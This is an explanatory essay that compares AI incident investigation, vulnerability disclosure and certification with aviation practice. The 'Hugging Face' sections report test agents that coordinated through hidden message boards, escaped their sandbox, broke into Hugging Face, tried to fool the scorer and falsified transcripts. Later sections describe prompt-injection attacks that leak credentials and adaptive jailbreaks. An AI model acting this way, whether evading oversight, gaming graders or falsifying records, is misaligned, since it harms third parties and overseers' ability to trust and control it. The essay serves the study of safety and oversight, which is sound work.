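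In the seaplane's case, a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail. A nut unscrewed in flight, the mechanism came apart and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* adds that investigators found maintenance practices and documents that could let such a mistake go unnoticed.

The NTSB can state an accident's cause without deciding who owes damages. Under the U.S. Code, no part of its report can be used as evidence in a civil action for damages. Federal regulations (eCFR) define the barred report as the one containing the board's determinations, including the probable cause. Families can still use the board's separate factual reports when they sue. Courts enforce this distinction. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a judge threw out both an NTSB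 report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to any it receives, but it may refuse to adopt them. The seaplane's manufacturer agreed to three, and its manual now tells mechanics to replace the lock ring at every repair. The NTSB closed those three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

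In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations. It closed 67 after an acceptable response from the recipient and 9 after an unacceptable one, an acceptance rate of 88 per cent for those 76. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent for every year from 1988 to 2008, a range so narrow that the figures are probably cumulative.

Some recipients fall well below these averages. A journalism centre found that the federal rail regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision. Six months later, its chairwoman complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that many of the safety gaps remained.

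Other countries investigate under Annex 13, international rules that generally call for a final report within a year. In Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), an IATA executive says national agencies publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under those rules. China has not published a final report on a 2022 airliner crash, and it is unclear when India will publish its report on the Ahmedabad disaster. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation says that agencies usually blame a shortage of expert staff, though some cases are sensitive because the crash may have been deliberate.

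### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, and an incident in July 2026 showed the need for one. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents with some safeguards turned off, on machines that should have had no open internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

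Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity involving internal credentials. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some while dealing with the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on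 21 July.

It had missed earlier chances to find out. OpenAI lists several in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July security response did not know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
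| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software library | Took the library offline, cancelled credentials, blocked the known route and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It reported that the models in the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

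The public account came out in instalments. Hugging Face released a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement at the same time. OpenAI gave a conference talk on 5 August and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. Outside researchers released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

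### An inquiry by invitation

Those researchers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation, which differ from the NTSB's in almost every respect.

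| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry? | The NTSB | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope? | The NTSB | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Who holds the evidence? | The NTSB takes custody | OpenAI supplied copies and added more on request |
| What does the company do? | Provides experts, who stay out of the analysis | Answered questions and commented on drafts |
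| Who controls publication? | The NTSB | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Who follows up? | The NTSB tracks each recommendation | Nobody: OpenAI's planned repairs were out of scope |

The inquiry still found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

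METR did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the affair. It also could not run the main model involved. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could delete what it disliked and refuse access next time. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The narrow scope therefore seems a bigger problem than the deletions. But the concern about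 access is reasonable. Unlike NTSB investigators, METR depends on companies inviting it to investigate. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its decisions during drafting, although it stands by its findings.

### Official probes and a proposed agency

Government inquiries followed. In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal communications and explain its leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also lists an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, a joint inquiry by a group of state attorneys general, and separate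 inquiries in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana.

These officials can investigate what METR could not, but most of them are looking for someone to hold responsible, which gives a company reason to be guarded. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike as an expert assisting its lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an expert's work confidential in later lawsuits. The NTSB, by contrast, keeps lawyers off its investigations. AI has voluntary inquiries with few powers and enforcement inquiries with other aims, but no body that can compel evidence solely to learn from it.

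GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September, argues that current law left this gap. Californian officials said that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

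- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours, legal promises of protection, for candid early reports.
- Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

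Better attribution would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could see the attack but not where it came from. Data preservation and follow-up match parts of the NTSB's method fairly closely, but the brief also calls for investigators to study events that harmed nobody.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported on 8 September that other experts wanted a new, permanent federal investigative agency. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urges the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The United States has tried a standing review body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but never one for AI.

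The party system would probably suit such an agency, because few people outside the developers understand their training systems. OpenAI's engineers could explain the test environment without choosing which weeks to investigate or editing the conclusions. Rival developers could also contribute expertise, although OpenAI would be unlikely to want them to read its training records. Congress would also need to fund the agency adequately and require it to publish its reports, because many crash reports are never published.

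### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran them

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that managers set the agents' goals and limits, and that an inquiry that starts from the models' behaviour risks building OpenAI's defence for it. They count 64 days between the first warning in May and the last shutdown in July, and describe ordinary operational failures: staff saw forbidden activity, let a test continue after an alert, and restarted testing two days after finding a serious compromise. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

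OpenAI's timeline supports much of this. An investigator doesn't need a theory of machine intentions to ask why one team's warning in May didn't reach the people making decisions in July. Similarly, in the 1978 Portland crash, a crew member knew that fuel was running low, but the captain didn't take it in.

The choice of remedy can depend on why a model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for investigating this, which it calls model forensics. A harmful action doesn't prove that a model had harmful aims, because the model may have misunderstood its task or had some other innocent reason. A simple filter may prevent a repeat of an honest mistake, but a model that was deliberately getting round its controls will get round the filter as well.

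In early July, OpenAI blocked the route that the agents had used to gain control of the software library, and rebuilding the library wiped their message board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board by another method. The fix had closed one route without removing the agents' reason to look for another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. That finding came from studying the agents' behaviour, but it points to something people can change, which is the choice of test tasks.

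Aviation investigators use both approaches. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a classification used in aviation that covers unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the wider organisation. In the July incident, the break-in would be an unsafe act and the impossible tasks a condition that led to it. The decision to let the June test continue would fall under supervision, and the warning that never reached the right people would fall under organisation. An inquiry limited to model behaviour would cover about half of these factors.

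### What a flight recorder for agents would hold

Investigators need the right records, which someone must decide to keep before an accident happens. In October 2024 a streetcar near Boston passed a red signal, entered a junction 26 miles an hour over the limit and derailed. It had no cameras, so the NTSB could not determine why the operator had failed to drive safely. The transit authority has since begun installing them.

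For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** cover everything that went into and came out of the system: the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts, text from web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions, all with times attached.
- **System records** give the exact model version, its settings, how the developer trained it and what changed in each update.
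- **Tool information** covers what the agent could use, how it got permission, what the tools returned and any errors.

An investigator can look for three kinds of cause: flaws in the system's design, problems in its surroundings such as a malicious web page, and errors in how the agent handled its task. A manager's decision to resume testing doesn't clearly fit any of the three, so to trace it an investigator would need internal messages, alert histories and interviews.

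Sensitive logs can't all go into a public report, so Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing edited versions. They also suggest keeping the full records for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of storing users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A 30-day limit on OpenAI's training records would have deleted the earliest evidence before the alert of 19 July, since the OpenAI agents left their first note 68 days earlier, on 12 May.

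A flight recorder stores readings from the aircraft's instruments in a crash-proof case. An agent's log is easier to corrupt. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, so the record showed a different command from the one they had run. It saw no large-scale falsification or successful deletion, but could not rule them out. Agents had also gained administrator control of the system holding their messages by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. An agent's recorder should therefore write to a system that the agent can't reach.

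Too much evidence can also be a problem. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Copies of the same model had made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warns that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

### Running it again

AI investigators have a great advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a crash. A developer that has kept the model, its settings and its environment can run the agent again and change one thing at a time. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during hacking exercises. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

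Replaying an incident is much harder with 1,200 agents that respond to one another and to live websites than with a single agent. Replay also requires access to the model. OpenAI encrypted the research model and withdrew it from research use, which preserved the evidence but left METR unable to experiment on the model. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access, on the developer's premises if necessary.

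Even a successful replay may not explain what happened inside the model. Anthropic reproduced in simulation the behaviour its models had shown in cybersecurity incidents. It then searched one model's training for the source of its biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. A model's written reasoning helps, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced an action. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and that training had rewarded them. It concludes only that this may have contributed.

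The NTSB also works with incomplete explanations, which is why it reports a *probable* cause. In 2023 a gas explosion at a sweet factory in Pennsylvania killed seven workers. Investigators traced the leak to a decayed pipe fitting near a cracked steam pipe but never identified what ignited the gas. They still made 18 new recommendations, including some on gas alarms and evacuation. Someone investigating an AI accident who can't explain the network's inner workings could likewise recommend that developers remove impossible tasks from tests, or give agents an acceptable way to give up.

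## Finding and disclosing vulnerabilities

Security researchers try to find faults, which they call vulnerabilities, before anyone exploits them, whereas crash investigators begin work after the damage has happened. Many of these researchers have no connection with the company whose product they test. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". It takes this definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the emergency response centre set up at Carnegie Mellon University after the Morris program.

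Someone who finds a software vulnerability can warn customers by publishing it, but this also tells attackers where to look. Telling only the maker avoids alerting attackers, but the maker may then do nothing for years. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows an agreed time for repair and then publishes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD* says the finder should wait because knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the software have no remedy.

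### A flaw in a photo library

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free code library that thousands of websites use to resize photos. When someone uploads a certain kind of damaged picture, the website sends back fragments of its server's memory, which may include passwords. The repair usually goes through six steps:

1. The researcher writes privately to the library's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and encloses the picture and instructions for repeating the fault.
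2. The maintainers repeat it on their own machines to confirm that it is real.
3. An organisation with authority to do so gives the flaw a CVE number, its entry in the shared public catalogue.
4. Analysts score its severity.
5. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it.
6. The maintainers publish an advisory naming the affected versions. Full technical details often follow some weeks later, once websites have had time to install the patch.

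A CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. A company can run a scanner that checks its software against the catalogue and lists the entries that apply. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, pointed out that other systems build on these numbers, for example to attach severity scores, and that AI had no equivalent. That paper introduced the AI Incident Database, which numbers AI incidents but not the flaws behind them.

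Severity scores mostly come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto standard among major vendors. In version 3.1, an analyst answers fixed questions, and each answer has a number. The photo flaw works over the internet (0.85) and needs no special conditions (0.77), no account (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85). Multiplying these numbers together and by a constant, 8.22, gives 3.9 for ease of attack. The flaw fully exposes secrets (0.56) but doesn't alter data or stop the site, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.6. These add up to 7.5, which counts as "high". If the flaw also let an attacker change data and shut the site down, it would score 9.8, or "critical".

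This basic score is the same whether the library runs on a hobbyist's blog or a hospital's website, so users have to adjust it for their own circumstances. Official scores can also take days or weeks to arrive. *VLAI* (2025) describes a language model that estimates severity sooner, from a flaw's written description. In live tests it agreed with the experts' eventual rating about 85 per cent of the time. Such estimates matter more now that NIST has stopped trying to process every entry.

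### Paying researchers and promising not to sue them

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs one on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with researchers. Under the program's May 2026 rules, a researcher must supply a working demonstration, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and several flaws with the same underlying cause earn one payment. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three business days.

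The scheme covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes harmful or false answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Researchers send reports of these problems to a separate email address. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack but covers only three in its reward programme. A researcher who finds a fault in a model's behaviour may therefore have to work out which channel accepts it before reporting it.

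Researchers also need protection, because testing a system's defences can look like attacking it. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic's promise covers anyone who, in the company's "sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow its rules. The FAA also decides whether a pilot qualifies for its waiver, but some of its conditions can be checked against records, such as the dated strip from NASA. Good faith is harder to prove, and the company whose system was broken into decides whether the researcher showed it.

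Companies cannot protect researchers in every case. If an image model produces sexual images of children, even keeping them as evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn researchers about this risk.

### One flaw in three rival agents

CERT/CC notes that AI systems have all the ordinary problems of software, plus others that come from training data, the model itself and how people use it. The six steps fit the ordinary problems well but not the others, as a case from 2025 shows.

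The security researcher Aonan Guan found that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions an outsider has planted in material it reads. The attack could make each agent leak secret credentials. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received a report in October 2025 and paid $100 the next month. GitHub first called its flaw a known issue that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

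Confirming a flaw in a model is often hard because the same input can produce different outputs. If an attack works once in twenty tries, an engineer who repeats it twenty times still has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker can keep trying until it does. A useful report would give a success rate, such as 5 in 100, and state exactly what the researcher tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

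Severity is also hard to score, because it depends on what the agent can reach. Anthropic asked Guan whether the technique could also steal more sensitive credentials, and raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 after Guan confirmed that it could. In a chatbot with no tools, a planted instruction might only produce a silly reply. The Next Web describes a case in which attackers tampered with a purchasing agent's memory so that it treated its spending limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000, and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed.

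Anthropic's response may explain why a flaw that scored 9.4 earned only $100. The company updated the security advice in its documentation, and its May 2026 rules set a discretionary $100 for reports that lead to that kind of change. If a similar rule applied in 2025, the payment reflected how little the company could repair rather than how much harm the flaw could do. Researchers who choose their work by what it pays would then neglect the flaws that are hardest to fix.

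This kind of flaw has no complete fix at present. A developer can strengthen the agent's standing instructions, clean the text it reads or filter what it writes, but The Next Web calls these measures partial at best. Retraining may help but can't guarantee that the behaviour is gone. Because an agent can't leak credentials it doesn't have, the surest protection is often to give it less access.

Downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep a flaw even after the developer fixes it, much as unpatched software does. Someone who runs a photo library wants the patch because the flaw endangers their own website, but a person who downloaded a model to misuse it wants to keep the flaw and will ignore the update.

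Publication, the last step, normally waits for the patch. A full account published earlier would help attackers while users are still exposed, but silence can also leave users at risk. According to The Next Web, Guan's main worry is that people still running older versions may never learn of the danger, because scanners have no CVE number to look for. The companies could have published a short advisory listing the affected versions and the access to withdraw, without describing the attack. The CVE catalogue can handle AI products when the fault is in their code. Three flaws in an Anthropic tool that connects models to code repositories received CVE numbers.

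### Telling the other developers

Guan sent three reports to three companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise tells researchers who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one separately. This puts the work on the person with the least time and the fewest contacts. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who reports a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' models have the same weakness.

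Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, incident databases and cybersecurity bodies, and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The forms differed widely, with 53 fields in one and seven in another. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and many researchers didn't know that the main developers had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" that for software.

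Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and looked to software disclosure as a model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that work like a mailing list with tags. For instance, Meta would subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its Llama model, and a government agency to those tagged "cybersecurity".

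FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher fills in one form with six required questions, and the software turns the answers into a standard report. The researcher then chooses recipients from a list of developers, agencies and databases. The list includes CERT/CC, whose staff can check whether other products share the flaw, arrange disclosure among the companies affected and issue a CVE number. McIlvenny's offer of CVE numbers suggests that the silence over Guan's flaws was partly a choice, not just the result of a gap in the catalogue.

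Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports by default. They have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI also can't make a company act on a report, and researchers who want a developer to hurry still depend on the threat of publication.

### Testing against someone who adapts

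In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained its design, as long as the key stayed secret. Security engineers now apply this rule to whole systems, because designs leak and are slow to replace, while changing a key can take minutes.

A language model has no secret key to protect it from misuse. Its resistance comes from training, is spread across billions of weights, and is perhaps supplemented by a filter. Anyone who downloads an open model has the complete design and can practise attacking it in private for as long as they like. Longpre and colleagues warn that some flaws affect many systems, so attacks developed this way may also work on models that can't be downloaded.

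Attackers make ordinary test scores misleading. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 harmful requests on a filter, and it blocks 9,900 of them. The score of 99 per cent would be a fair guide to future performance if users sent similar requests at random. But an attacker looks for one of the 100 that got through, uses it every time and tells other people. Even if the developer then blocks all 100, the attacker can write new ones to get past the improved filter.

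An adaptive test imitates a real attacker. The testers know how the defence works and revise their attacks after each failure, until they get through or run out of time. The result is best reported as the effort needed to break the defence, such as 40 hours for a skilled team. A fixed set of questions can't measure this effort, because nobody is adapting the questions to get past the defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, found that many published defences for language models failed when testers adapted their attacks to them. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies, published in January 2026, in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. Most real attackers have less skill and patience than researchers, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't predict how often a casual attempt will work. But if even one skilled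 attacker publishes a method, others can copy it.

### Cathedral's way in

A dispute in October 2026 tested Anthropic's safe harbour. Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to find routes into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral said the agents could reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models, and that they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

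Both sides agree that Cathedral got in, but they disagree about whether it kept to the rules of the bounty programme. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

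Anthropic's rules allow a researcher to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. They forbid deliberately looking at stored communications and require the researcher to report any data seen by accident. These limits suit a person who opens one file, sees what it is and stops. An AI agent may open a hundred files before anyone checks its work, and its operator may struggle afterwards to give a full account of what it opened. Companies that want outsiders to test them with agents will probably have to say how closely someone must supervise the agents and what logs to keep.

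Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that belong to its suppliers and refers researchers to the suppliers' own rules. This makes legal sense, since Anthropic can't authorise attacks on someone else's product. But real intruders often come in through a supplier, so a test that excludes suppliers will miss a likely route. A standard promise for AI research, published by HackerOne in January 2026, partly addresses this problem. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and to support researchers if third parties pursue them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That support may help in a dispute with a supplier, but it doesn't give researchers immunity.

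The repair went fairly well. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the software until the supplier had confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He judged that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

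Cathedral's motives were mixed. It sells AI security tools to government and business, so a break-in at a famous company is good advertising. But bounties rely on self-interest, and the quality of a finding doesn't depend on why someone looked for it. The arrangement is weak because Anthropic decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith, while Cathedral controls much of the evidence about what its agents did. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of to the agency that punishes them. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could play a similar role here by holding the researcher's logs and ruling on whether the test stayed within its limits.

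### Ninety days becomes thirty

A short disclosure deadline may expire before the maintainers can write a patch, while a long one gives attackers more time to find the same flaw. Ninety days has been a common choice. Both risks have grown now that AI tools find flaws so quickly, because attackers are more likely to make the same discovery and maintainers have far more reports to deal with.

Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, is shortening its deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. The table gives the main targets in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which replace a 90-day limit.

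| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | Publish after 30 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Any other severity | Publish after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| The maintainer is close to a fix | Allow 14 more days on request |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Allow 7 days, and perhaps 7 more |
| The maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days | Bring in an outside coordinator |
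| A patch is out | Wait about 30 days before giving full technical details |

Anthropic also says that a human researcher generally confirms each finding before it is reported, and that it tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. The shorter deadlines would be unfair without this restraint, because a volunteer who could repair one flaw in 30 days couldn't repair fifty in the same time. Anthropic's bounty rules are less demanding of Anthropic itself. Outsiders who find a flaw in its systems must wait for its written confirmation before publishing, and the rules set no deadline for giving it.

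Repairs are already falling behind reports of flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes work by the firm Alt Security on software that uses the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Makers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers made public, but many of the dozens that the firm had reported privately remained unfixed. Publicity may speed up repairs, or the researchers may only have waited for fixes before publishing, as coordinated disclosure recommends.

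The backlog in open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, appears to be much larger. The head of Endor Labs, a security firm, said in June 2026 that fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months had patches. Endor Labs sells help with this problem, so the figure isn't neutral, but maintainers and large users also describe a flood of reports.

The statement accompanied the launch of Akrites, an effort to coordinate repairs. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and other companies. Previously, several firms might report the same flaw and send the maintainers conflicting patches. Akrites has a shared response team and a single disclosure process, so a maintainer deals with one partner. Members contribute engineers or money. If an important package has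 no maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and issue the fix itself.

This puts effort where it is lacking, because finding flaws has become easier than repairing them. The announcement sets no target for how many flaws Akrites should fix or how fast. At the launch, JPMorganChase's security chief made the sensible proposal to count the patches that users have installed rather than those that maintainers have published. Akrites plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike, which may mean telling some users about a flaw before others. Every extra person who knows makes a leak more likely, and a leaked patch can show attackers where the flaw is.

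## Certifying a system before use

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it accredits, that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. Airliners undergo their hardest examination before they carry passengers, whereas bug bounties and disclosure deadlines deal with software that people already use.

### From a failure to a line of code

Engineers first list the ways each system could fail and judge how bad the consequences of each failure would be. That judgement sets the highest probability of that failure the regulator will accept. For software, it also sets an assurance level, which determines how much evidence the maker must produce. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, each with a number of objectives the maker must show it has met.

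| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | A reading light goes out | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
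| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, gives the figure for minor failures in its rules for vertical take-off aircraft, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Regulators use "extremely improbable" to mean one in a billion, as the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024) explains.

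Communications of the ACM's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* traces the one-in-a-billion target for flight controls to the 1970s, when NASA was studying aircraft that only a computer could keep stable. The FAA first proposed that the control system should be as reliable as the wings, meaning it should never fail. Engineers could not design to that standard, so in May 1974 the FAA sent NASA a one-page memo with a numerical target. Regulators usually justify the number from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. If an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which was a convenient guess, each may happen once in a billion hours.

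The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* treats calculated failure probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also requires designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, regardless of the calculated probability, and to ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. Failures that share a cause count as a single failure.

Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever its triggering inputs occur. Regulators therefore assess the work that went into the software instead of predicting how often it will fail. Suppose a requirement states that a warning light must come on within two seconds when usable fuel drops below 500 kilograms. Programmers write the code and record which lines carry out that requirement. Testers try 501, 500 and 499 kilograms, and a broken fuel sensor. They then trace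 each line of code back to a requirement and delete or justify any line that serves none. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) spells out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, that software built to the standard deserves a stated degree of confidence. Holloway and Graydon observed that this argument relies on the system requirements and a separate safety assessment. If someone misclassifies a hazard, the programmers can meet every objective for the wrong level.

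### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Something close to this happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing judged that an unwanted activation in normal flight would be a "major" failure, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have applied. Instead, Boeing let MCAS act on one airflow-angle sensor, although the aircraft carried two. The military tanker whose record Boeing had cited to regulators used two sensors for its system.

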